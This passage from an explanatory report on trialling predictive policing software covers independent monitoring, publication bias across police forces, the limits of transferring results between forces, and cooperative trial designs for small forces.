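Someone outside the project should also review the figures partway through the trial and have the power to stop it. Stopping it should require fairly strong evidence, because a few bad weeks can happen by chance, but the people running the trial should not decide whether chance explains them.

### Unpublished pilots and other forces' results

Publishing only successes can make a useless system look effective. Suppose 20 forces each test a map that has no effect, and all apply the usual standard for statistical significance. There is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them will find a significant fall in crime. If that force issues a press release and the other 19 quietly cancel their subscriptions, the next buyer will see one successful trial and no failures. A public register could prevent this if forces had to enter each pilot before it began, with its planned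 measurements and end date.

Anonymity causes a milder version of the problem. Babuta withheld the force's name so that officers could speak freely, and Jabri promised not to name the city. Both decisions are understandable, but another force considering the same product cannot call to ask what happened next.

The results of a well-run and fully published trial may still not hold elsewhere. The Kent divisions in the PredPol trial each covered more than ten times the area of Southwest Los Angeles, and their analysts worked from different information. Officers in the Los Angeles divisions patrolled each square for about half an hour a day, which a force with fewer officers or more calls might not manage. Even within Shreveport, methods and results differed between two commands.

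Software also changes. HunchLab has been sold and renamed since the Philadelphia experiment. The experiment's rule of three cells per district also made the software less accurate than it would normally be. A force that buys the current version can't assume it will perform better or worse than the version tested.

A force can copy another force's trial design more safely than it can rely on its results. It can repeat the silent test on its own streets for little more than the cost of an analyst's time, then use the system in a limited way for a few weeks to find out how much patrol time it can spare. A small force will probably never have enough burglaries for its own randomised comparison, but it could join several others that agree to use the same map, patrols and measurements. Organising this is harder than buying the software.
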